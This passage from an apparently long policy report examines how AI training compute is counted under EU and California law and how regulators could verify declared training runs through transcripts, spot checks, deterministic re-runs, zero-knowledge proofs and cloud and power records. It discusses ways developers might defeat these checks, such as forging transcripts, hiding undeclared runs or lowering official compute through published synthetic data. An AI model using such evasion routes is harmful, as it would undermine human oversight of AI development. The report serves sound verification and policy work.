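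The rule on distillation is the most debatable of these. Suppose M's developer trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens generated by M. Training the student takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps the text private, generating it adds 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total of 1.04 × 10²⁵ just exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer publishes the text, the total falls to 2.4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold, although the student is the same. The 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to develop M does not count in either case.

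There is a case for each exclusion. A provider that trains on text from the web cannot know how much of it was generated by models or how much compute that took. M's own compute already appears in M's notification, and a student model often acquires only some of its teacher's capabilities. Together, however, the exclusions let a developer lower a model's official compute by publishing data. Erben and colleagues warn that every such definition encourages designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. They suggest counting, by default, all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria.

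The European Commission published these rules on 18 July 2025, according to the official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update, mentions guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026. The year is probably an error, since the day and month are identical.

### Thresholds and the margin of error

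The main legal thresholds do not all use the same definition of compute.

| Threshold | Consequence | Which compute counts | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU) | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text | Compute directly contributing to parameter updates | Above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | The Act presumes systemic risk | Cumulative compute, by the annex's rules | Above, at 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
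| 10²⁶ operations (California) | The model is a "frontier model" under state law | Original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer | Below |
| One third of the original model's compute (EU) | A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider | Compute spent on the modification | Depends on the total used for M |

Exceeding the lowest threshold only indicates that a model is general-purpose. The Commission says that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it can do just one kind of task. The Commission had suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP in its consultation draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final texts. It raised the threshold to 10²³ because its examples below that figure were research models from non-commercial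 groups.

California's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations and explicitly includes later training. A second run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on M's last checkpoint would therefore take M past 10²⁶, even if the developer declared it as a separate project. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether M's current total in California is 4.2 or 5.0 × 10²⁵. Both totals are below the threshold, but the ambiguity could affect whether the law covers a model closer to it.

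Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU also raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, since 10²⁵ covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still lists the threshold as 10²⁵.

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, provided the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A declared figure of 5.0 × 10²⁵ for M therefore implies a true value between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁵, a range well above the threshold. If M's developer reported only the main run's 3.6 × 10²⁵, the range would end at 4.7 × 10²⁵ and exclude the true total.

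Near the threshold, the margin is wide enough to change the legal result. If a provider estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. The provider need not notify yet because its estimate is below the threshold, though the true figure may already be above it. For any estimate from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission expects providers just below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, which should catch some of these cases as the estimates improve.

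A margin of this size is reasonable for a forecast made before training begins but generous for a finished run, when the developer knows how many tokens the model trained on and how long the chips ran.

### One third of which total?

Under section 3.2 of the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This rule is in paragraph 63, although other passages refer to it as paragraph 60.

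Imagine a company that spends 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on further training of M. Whether it becomes a provider depends on the figure it uses for M:

| Figure used for M | One third | Does 1.5 × 10²⁵ exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.67 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Main run only, 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Total unknown, so the EU threshold of 10²⁵ replaces it | 0.33 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

M is a model with systemic risk, so the cumulative total applies under the guidelines, and the company is not a provider. But the company may have no way of knowing this, because the EU documentation form does not give downstream companies the training compute. If M's developer had published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the company could calculate 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this figure would leave out the compute used for private synthetic data and post-training. The company would then wrongly conclude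 that it had become a provider. Even using the correct total doesn't settle the question, because that total is uncertain, and the threshold of one third of it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold instead. This rule gives a definite answer, but it is strict for models as large as M. A modification that used only 7 per cent of M's compute would make the modifier a provider.

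The modified version would count as a model with systemic risk, and the company would have to notify the Commission and take on the resulting duties. But its documentation would only need to cover the modification.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. A fixed limit would have covered modest changes to large models but not drastic changes to small ones. The rule applies to each modification separately. If each company compared its own work with M, three companies could each add 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in turn and nearly double M's compute without any of them becoming a provider. The guidelines don't specify whether the third company's "original model" is M or the version it received from the second.

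The rule seems to affect few companies for now. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed when the guidelines were in draft that no existing modification reached a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The final guidelines also describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### What counts as one run

All these totals depend on knowing where a run begins and ends. Erben and colleagues observe that continuous and multi-stage training make it increasingly unclear what counts as a separate "training run". The EU's lifecycle rule puts the beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, but the counting rules do not settle several cases.

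Restarts are the simplest case. Suppose a hardware fault corrupts M's weights after 10 trillion tokens, and engineers return to a checkpoint saved at 9 trillion. Training on the lost trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A count based on chip time includes this compute, but 6PD with the planned 15 trillion tokens does not. The Commission's general rule would probably exclude it, since the lost work contributed nothing to the final weights. The difference is about 7 per cent, so either figure would fit within the 30 per cent margin.

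Training several versions from one base model can affect whether the compute total crosses the threshold for systemic risk. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and then train two separate versions from the result, one for programming and one for conversation, at 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each version's total is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, but their combined total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above it, even with the shared pre-training counted only once. The lifecycle rule treats both versions as one model, which suggests using the combined total. But the counting rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the conversation version gained nothing from the programming branch. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict. A registry could avoid it by recording a total for each version and naming the checkpoint where the branches separated.

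A model that is trained indefinitely has no final compute total. If M's developer kept the same 12,000 chips training M at the same rate, they would add about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day. Starting from 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, M would pass California's threshold in about four months. The EU rules can handle this because a provider below 10²⁵ FLOP must monitor its running total throughout the model's life. A running total used to identify a model needs a date.

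When several firms share the work, their compute can be hard to add up. Suppose two firms each train a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then average the weights. Neither firm has crossed the threshold alone, but the European Commission includes the compute behind all merged weights, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of each firm's figure came from the same shared checkpoint, adding the two figures would count that checkpoint twice, and the compute actually spent would be only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The annex doesn't mention double counting, but nothing in it suggests that the same operations should count twice. If a consortium has a model built for it and puts it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

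The total also changes as a project goes on. Working from limited public information, Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross a threshold. They recommend an initial notification once the developer has decided how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training, then a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. If M's developer planned 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of post-training but ended up using 0.6 × 10²⁵, it would forecast a total of 4.6 × 10²⁵ in the first notification and report 5.0 × 10²⁵ in the last. Someone comparing only the totals could think they belonged to two different models.

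### Estimates from outside

Outsiders often have to estimate a model's compute because its developer has not published it. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that the figures for proprietary models, such as those in the GPT-4 and Gemini classes, are estimates. Compute is easier to estimate for open models because their developers often publish the model's size and the number of training tokens. According to the same article, the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

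Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has made the broadest count. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported at the time of the guidelines that Epoch had identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ FLOP level, with another 126 that might exceed it. Epoch therefore could not confidently place nearly two in five of these models above or below the lowest EU threshold. The count dates from July 2025, so it excludes models released in 2026.

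An outsider who knew that M had 400 billion parameters, and guessed that it trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, would estimate between 2.4 and 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the compute of the main run but not M's full total, because the outsider doesn't know about the private data or the post-training. If the developer had also kept the parameter count secret, the range would be much wider.

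Such estimates can show that a model is far above a threshold. They cannot settle a case close to one.

### How many models share a figure

A compute figure is enough to tell whether a model is above a legal threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, but not to identify which of the models above that threshold a document is about.

EU notifications give compute to two significant figures, which allows 90 values between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, but the 30 per cent margin is too wide for most of these distinctions to be meaningful. Two declarations are certain to refer to different amounts of compute only if one is more than about 1.86 times the other, because otherwise their ranges overlap. Only about four steps of that size fit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, and about 11 between 10²³ and 10²⁶. If the 201 models in Epoch's count were spread evenly over those 11 steps, each step would hold about 18 models.

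M could be confused with a real model, Llama 3 405B. M's main run took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 5 per cent less than RTR's figure for Llama 3 405B. An official who had only these two numbers could not tell whether they were for two models or were two estimates for the same one. An official could just as easily mistake M for two models if one document gives the compute of its main run and another gives the cumulative total.

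Compute figures are more useful for ruling out a match than for confirming one. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 8 × 10²² FLOP, several hundred times less than M did, so no margin of error could explain the difference. This works only if both figures follow the same counting rules and refer to the same stage of training. A mismatch also doesn't show that the models are unrelated, because a small model distilled from M would have a very different figure too.

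A training run is much easier to identify from the numbers used to calculate its total compute than from the total itself. Erben and colleagues recommend that notifications include the length of training, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the basic architecture. Many developers might reach 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but few would do so with 400 billion parameters on 12,000 H100s over 88 days, and fewer still would start on the same date. Developers are likely to regard these details as more sensitive than the total, but an authority will need them, in confidence if necessary, to recognise a particular run by its compute.

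## Proving that a declared run produced the declared weights

An authority that knows the chip count, dates and architecture of M's main run can recognise that run in other documents, but those details still come only from the developer. The developer claims that training on the declared 15 trillion tokens, with the declared code and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, produced weights with the declared hash. An inspector who hashes the stored weights confirms only that they are the declared weights. The hash would match even if the developer had copied the weights from a competitor or trained them on undeclared text, because a hash depends only on the numbers in the file.

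### The training transcript

To check the rest of the claim, a verifier needs evidence from the run itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls this evidence a training transcript. It consists of the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw them, and the saved checkpoints. The developer hashes each item and files the hashes, so it cannot change the transcript later without detection. A verifier can then load one checkpoint, train it on the listed data up to the next checkpoint, and compare the result with the one the developer saved.

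For this to work, a checkpoint must contain more than the weights. Training software commonly keeps two running averages for each weight, which help determine how far the next step moves it. It also tracks its place in the data and the state of its random number generator. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, warn that leaving any of this out can change the rest of the run. If M's developer stores each weight and its two averages at four bytes apiece, a checkpoint takes up 4.8 terabytes, six times the 800 gigabytes of M's released weights.

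Suppose M's main run had a million steps of 15 million tokens each, and the developer saved a checkpoint at the start and after every 1,000 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into 1,000 segments. Each segment covers 15 billion tokens and took 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or about two hours on M's 12,000 chips. The checkpoints together fill 4.8 petabytes, but their hashes fit in 32 kilobytes.

### The chance of catching a false segment

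Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The verifier therefore re-runs only some segments, chosen at random. If k of N segments are false and the verifier checks s of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

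P = 1 − (N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1).

With 100 false segments among M's 1,000, two checks would succeed with probability 1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999), or 19 per cent. More checks give these results:

| False segments out of 1,000 | 10 checked (1% of the run's compute) | 50 checked (5%) | 200 checked (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
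| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |

A spot check of any segment would expose a developer who invented the whole transcript. Spot checks are much less likely to catch a developer who trained on undeclared data for two hours of an 88-day run. Even if ten segments were false, the verifier would have to re-run 258, over a quarter of the run, for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

A single false segment can also hide a switch between runs. If a 1,000-segment transcript switches from one run to another at checkpoint 600, all but one of its segments may be genuine, yet the first 599 played no part in producing the final weights. The switch usually shows up as an abnormally large change in the weights, so a verifier should re-run the segments with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

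Xia and colleagues measured how much such signals help when a client pays another company to fine-tune a model. They ranked training steps by unusual changes in the model's error and in the size of its updates. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the high-ranked group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting for how strongly each step changes the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps where the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two learning-rate tests. When it missed the skipped updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer than purely random checks to reach the same chance of success. These comparisons relied on knowing where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not. The company being audited also supplies the figures behind the ranking, so some checks must stay random.

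The developer has to file all the hashes before anyone draws the sample. If it knew which segments the verifier would choose, it could make those genuine and invent the rest. Xia and colleagues propose drawing the sample with a value that a public source of random numbers publishes after the developer has filed the hashes.

### From ownership disputes to regulation

Re-running parts of a training run began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that a developer keep its checkpoints and a list of the data used at each step, which a thief with only the final weights would lack. They assumed that a cheat would want to use less compute than the original training used.

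Shavit explains that regulators face a harder problem, because a company hiding a forbidden run has that run's true transcript to work from when it writes a false one. The company might also pay for twice the computing to avoid detection. Researchers have since shown that forged transcripts can pass the early schemes' checks. Later proposals therefore limit what a developer may choose and add tests that cover every segment.

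Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights from a short seed by a publicly known method, so that anyone can recreate them. Without this rule, a developer could present an already trained model as the random starting point, or declare one long run as several short ones.

Choi and colleagues extend the rule to the order of the data, in a scheme they call proof-of-training-data. The developer hashes every item in the data set, joins the hashes, adds a small random number of its own and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the whole order, so a developer can't finish training and then adjust the declared data until they seem to explain the weights. The verifier needs only the hashes of the data to recompute the seed.

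Choi and colleagues also test whether each checkpoint was trained on the data declared for it. Just after training on a segment, a model predicts that segment's text slightly better than similar text it was not trained on, and the advantage then fades. The verifier samples 1 per cent of the text in each segment and checks that the advantage appears at the right checkpoint. Together with checking the seed, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. That is little more than re-running ten of M's segments would take, and it covers all 1,000 segments.

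In experiments with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the test detected invented checkpoints, joins between runs, and segments where the developer had skipped even a small part of the data. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for M, but seemed weaker near the end of training.

The test cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy of that text to check, but re-running the segment can. In the GPT-2 experiments, retraining revealed undeclared computer code that made up 5 per cent of a segment. A modest addition in a few segments could still go undetected. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics, not proofs, and say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

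Their rule on data order also excludes reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's own attempts before the run begins. If M's developer used reinforcement learning in post-training, it could prove the main run under this scheme but not the last stage, which produced the weights customers use.

Transcripts contain nearly everything a competitor would want to know. Shavit proposes giving the authority only hashes and loading the files themselves onto a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster re-runs the chosen segments, and the verifier learns only whether they matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates partial re-running of this kind as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

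### The same step on different chips

An honest re-run can still give different numbers because chips add in different orders, which changes the rounding. This also happens during inference, but in training each small discrepancy carries over into the next step. After a thousand steps, two honest parties may have noticeably different weights and entirely different hashes.

Jia and colleagues, like Choi and colleagues, accept a re-run if its weights are close enough to the declared ones. But a dishonest developer could exploit any tolerance, so later researchers have tried to make re-runs produce exactly the same weights.

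*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the trainer calculates with more digits than it needs and then rounds. Rounding removes most differences between chips. Occasionally one chip's value falls just above a rounding boundary and another's just below it, so the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

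The main obstacle for a model like M is storing the record of rounding decisions. One step of fine-tuning GPT-2 on 512 tokens produced about 18 megabytes of compressed records, or 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, M's 15 trillion tokens would need over 500 petabytes, about a hundred times the space of all its checkpoints, and M's larger layers would increase the total. The auditor needed only about 20 recorded decisions per step, so nearly all of that storage would be wasted. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which decisions the auditor will need and store only those.

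Another approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this. With it, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 per cent longer on an A100, a data-centre chip, and 374 per cent longer on a smaller chip. The library worked only with four-byte numbers and on one chip at a time, while M's developer used 12,000 chips.

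The number of chips matters because a verifier will rarely have as many as the developer. With 100 chips of the same type, a verifier would need over ten days to re-run one of M's segments, and dividing the work among 100 chips instead of 12,000 changes the order of the additions. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists one system that lets a developer make its own runs repeatable for about 2 per cent extra time, but the results are identical only if the arrangement of chips stays the same. A system that works across different hardware took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training.

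CertiSum avoids the problem by making sums exact. If a number format has enough room for every intermediate total, the computer never rounds during the addition, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. This is often possible in training with four-bit numbers, because their products have few digits. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results would have fitted in such a format. The software identifies results it can prove exact and calculates the others by slower methods.

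Over 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The results also stayed the same when the researchers divided the work differently among AMD chips. On larger inputs, steps took 12 to 61 per cent longer than in ordinary four-bit training but were still faster than in the usual 16-bit format. This is the most promising method for outside audits, but 200 steps is a tiny fraction of M's million steps, and the method applies only to training in this four-bit format.

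Developers already want repeatable training because it makes faults easier to trace. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, even though fixing the order of additions can slow one major part of the calculation by up to 37.9 per cent. In reinforcement learning, one program usually writes the model's answers and another trains on them, so the two must also be made to agree. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports making them agree bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another project that made the whole process reproducible, using software that writes answers about 34 per cent more slowly. A verifier could therefore repeat a stretch of reinforcement learning exactly, even though the developer could not have committed to the data beforehand.

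### Settling a disagreement

If the re-run gives a different hash, someone has to decide whether the developer cheated or the verifier made a mistake. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure for a client who hires two companies to carry out the same training. If their final hashes differ, a referee proceeds as follows:

1. The referee compares the two companies' checkpoint hashes and finds the first segment where they diverge.
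2. Both companies repeat that segment and save checkpoints more often. The referee narrows the disagreement again, until it concerns one training step.
3. Each company sends hashes of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. If the companies agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its result, the referee calculates that one operation, for example a matrix multiplication.

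The client gets the correct result if at least one company is honest. If both cheat in the same way, the referee has no disagreement to examine.

Hiring a second company to train M would take another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so no regulator would do it routinely. The procedure is more useful after a failed spot check. M's developer and the verifier would already disagree about one segment, and the referee could settle the disagreement with a single calculation instead of two hours of computation on 12,000 chips. All parties would need software that gives identical results on their hardware, or rounding differences would look like fraud.

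### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Re-running the training requires a computer with access to the secret data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would let others check the run without seeing either, as it does for a single answer from a service. The developer commits to the data and to the starting and final weights, then proves that the declared method leads from the starting weights to the final ones. Unlike a spot check, the proof covers every training step, including the model's predictions, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, and the adjustment itself.

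Progress has been quick, but from a very low base. When Sun, Bai and colleagues published *zkDL* in 2023, they knew of no earlier system that could prove training for networks with millions of parameters. A system published the following year, which Srivastava and colleagues used for comparison, needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model on 16 pictures, though Arun and colleagues put the time at about 15 minutes. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes, so its size is not the difficulty.

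*VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) apply such proofs to language models, but only to a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point, since the large original model stays fixed, and notes that developers can combine the proofs for single steps into one certificate for a whole run. For a fine-tune of M, the certificate would prove descent from M, which would be very useful to a registry, but it would not prove how M's own weights were produced.

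*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof produced in 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, the largest in this group of results. A verifier can check the proof in under half a second. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the proof shows how well the committed model performs on that text. This could stop a developer from submitting a weaker model under M's name, but it would not show which data or how much compute went into M, so it should not count as evidence for the claim at the start of this section.

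A full proof of a frontier training run is far out of reach. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that producing a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation it proves. At that ratio, proving M's 88-day run on the same 12,000 chips would take its developer about 2,400 years.

The developer could instead prove a random sample of steps, as an earlier system called VeriML does. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this approach as probabilistic rather than full verification. At the same 10,000-fold overhead, proving one of M's steps would occupy all the chips for about 21 hours. Proving ten would take almost nine days and would give a 95 per cent chance of catching a developer only if it had falsified at least about 26 per cent of the run. For M, re-running segments on a trusted cluster gives far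 more assurance for the same money, provided both sides can agree on a cluster. The developer could also train inside attested hardware, which has the weaknesses already described for commercial services.

### What a valid transcript leaves open

If M's transcript passes, the verifier has good evidence that training on the declared data from the declared starting weights would produce weights that match the filed hash. If the seed depends on the data, the developer is also very unlikely to have found a second data set that explains the weights equally well.

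This would help the regulator with the three documents. If "M preview" was a saved checkpoint from M's main run, its hash would appear in the transcript, and the regulator could see how far training had gone when the laboratory tested it. The regulator could also easily recognise a continuation that the developer declares as a separate project. Its training would start from existing weights instead of a random seed, so its transcript would have to begin with the hash of a checkpoint, in this case M's last one.

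The transcript of the main run accounts for only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of M's cumulative 5.0 × 10²⁵. Post-training and the generation of private text each need their own transcript. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate the nine trillion tokens that the developer discarded, but those tokens would not appear in any training transcript because M never trained on them.

A transcript identifies the text M learned from, but not who or what wrote it. If a rival's model had generated much of that text, M would be partly distilled from that model, and every segment of the transcript would still pass verification.

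A valid transcript also does not rule out other runs. Shavit notes that companies that voluntarily published hashed transcripts would not prove that they had not also trained undisclosed models. M's developer could file a perfect transcript for M and use other chips to train the "internal model" mentioned in the incident report, without a transcript or a filing. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes accounting for all large-scale use of AI chips, so that a verifier would also ask what the developer's remaining chips were doing during those 88 days.

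## Audits, outside evidence and undeclared runs

Running thousands of chips for three months produces ordinary business records, because someone has to buy the chips, power them and pay for the hours. These records exist even for models the developer never registered, and they can help show what the developer's other chips were doing. A log, bill or other document becomes an audited record once an independent party checks it against other evidence.

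Suppose M's developer rented its 12,000 H100s and can show an invoice for 3 March to 29 May. The invoice is good evidence of the chip count and the dates, because the cloud company counted the hours for its own purposes. A spreadsheet from the developer with the same figures would add little. If the electricity company's meters also show heavy use on those dates, the evidence is stronger, because the two companies measured different things independently. Two records from one monitoring program would agree even if the program were wrong. A fine for false entries also gives people a reason to get the figures right.

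### What each record shows

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it ties to a run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster log | Developer or cloud company | Job number, dates, chips, average utilisation, saved checkpoints | Work on other clusters |
| Cloud bill | Cloud company and customer | Customer, type and number of chips, hours | What the chips computed |
| Chip inventory with serial numbers | Manufacturer and owner | Particular chips, their owner and their location | Whether the chips were busy |
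| Electricity use | Electricity company and data centre | Heavy use of a building on certain dates | Which job used the power |
| Staff testimony | Engineers, managers, accountants | The purpose of a run and the names people used for it | Exact figures |

The cluster log is the only one of these records that leads directly to the weights. The auditor can use the bill to find the chips, the log to find the job that ran on them, and the log's checkpoint entries to find the files the job saved. If the log also contains a hash of each checkpoint, the auditor can match the run to specific weights. This would help identify the "internal model" in the regulator's third document. If the incident report gave an exact time, the auditor could use the log to find which checkpoint was loaded on the chips running that model.

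Erben and colleagues want developers to keep much the same details for verification as they would report in notifications. These details don't include a hash or version number, so they would give a regulator good evidence about a run but no direct link to the model. The researchers would also accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips and complete logs would be unwieldy.

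### Comparing two compute figures

The simplest check compares two of the developer's own estimates and needs no outside records. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommend that developers estimate training compute from both the hardware and the architecture. If the two estimates differ more than tenfold, or conflict with other information about the training, they would treat this as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the numbers used to calculate each estimate.

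When figures are reported honestly, the two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two. In a comparison based on 23 estimates, they differed by a factor of about 1.4. Even that is more than the 30 per cent margin the Commission allows, so comparing the methods can't show whether a provider has kept within it.

Gaps between twofold and tenfold are a bigger problem. Suppose the hardware figure for M is 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the architecture figure is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold for systemic risk. The lower figure is far outside the 30 per cent margin, yet the two differ only 5.6-fold. If the regulator acted only on tenfold gaps, a model that used almost 10²⁶ FLOP could be filed as below 10²⁵. A better rule would require an explanation for any gap above twofold and keep the tenfold limit as grounds for opening a case.

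Erben and colleagues suggest using the harmonic mean of the two figures as the final estimate. For this pair it is 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold but less than a third of M's true compute. Averaging makes sense when two honest estimates differ slightly, but if they differ more than fivefold, at least one is badly wrong and the regulator needs to find out which.

Both figures also come from the same company. According to the study, comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting, so the check mainly catches careless errors.

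### The sample figures in the EU form

Sample entries in the EU's *Model Documentation Form* can show how an auditor would check declared hardware use against declared compute. The sample hardware entry is 4 × 10⁵ days on A100 chips and 2 × 10⁵ days on H100s, and the sample compute entry is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The form gives these as separate examples, so a mismatch between them is not an error in the form. In a real filing, both entries would have to describe the same run.

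If these were the figures for a single run, the auditor would first calculate what the chips could have done at full speed. An A100 can perform about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and an H100 about 9.89 × 10¹⁴. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the maximum is

(4 × 10⁵ × 86,400 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) + (2 × 10⁵ × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The declared 2.4 × 10²⁵ would therefore require about 86 per cent utilisation. Language-model training typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues, so the auditor would ask for an explanation.

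One possible innocent explanation is that the H100s trained with 8-bit numbers, which would double their peak speed and reduce the utilisation to 53 per cent. The form also requires only one significant figure for chip days, so the true numbers behind 4 × 10⁵ and 2 × 10⁵ could imply a utilisation anywhere from 72 to 108 per cent. Even 72 per cent is suspiciously high for 16-bit training, but a second significant figure would make the check much more precise.

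Other sample entries would fail more clearly. The form's sample energy figure is 100 megawatt-hours, which averages about 7 watts per chip over 600,000 chip days. An A100 can draw 400 watts and an H100 up to 700. At full power, the chips alone would have used about 7,200 megawatt-hours. The sample model size of 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters and dataset size of 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens give 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the architecture formula. The sample compute figure is 3.7 times higher, a gap that the tenfold rule would allow.

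### Evidence from cloud companies and power meters

Outside records make it possible to check a training run without relying on the developer's own figures. Cloud companies already collect data on how customers use their chips, which they need for billing and maintenance. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators use these data to determine what kind of work a customer did and how much. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for long enough is a strong sign of a large training run.

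The invoice for M's main run sets an upper limit on its compute. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 12,000 H100s could have performed 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 88 days. At 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, they would have performed 1.8 to 5.4 × 10²⁵, which is consistent with the declared 3.6 × 10²⁵. The invoice could not confirm the exact figure, but a declaration of 5 × 10²⁴ would look implausibly low beside it unless the developer could explain why it had used so little of the capacity it paid for.

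Electricity use gives a rougher estimate. Suppose the data centre used 30,000 megawatt-hours for the run, and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew between 1.0 and 1.4 kilowatts. The chips then ran for a total of 21 to 30 million hours, which is consistent with the 25.3 million hours declared for M. But an auditor who didn't know the utilisation could only place the compute between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

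Cloud evidence is less valuable when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, because the source is not independent. The European authorities would also need help from abroad, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support a declaration. This seems sensible for honest developers, who could easily prove their figures.

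The study also considers estimating compute from a model's test scores, which usually improve with more training compute. Such estimates could help officials choose which declarations to check, but they are weak evidence about any one model because better training methods and distillation can produce high scores with much less compute.

### Powers to inspect and duties to audit

The European Commission can now demand some of this evidence. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how it obtains access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can request the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model, with as much access as the provider's own employees have.

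The regulation requires the provider to ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation, but not to prove that the model it supplies is the one on the market. A provider could give officials full access to an old version of M by mistake, and they might test it thoroughly without noticing the error.

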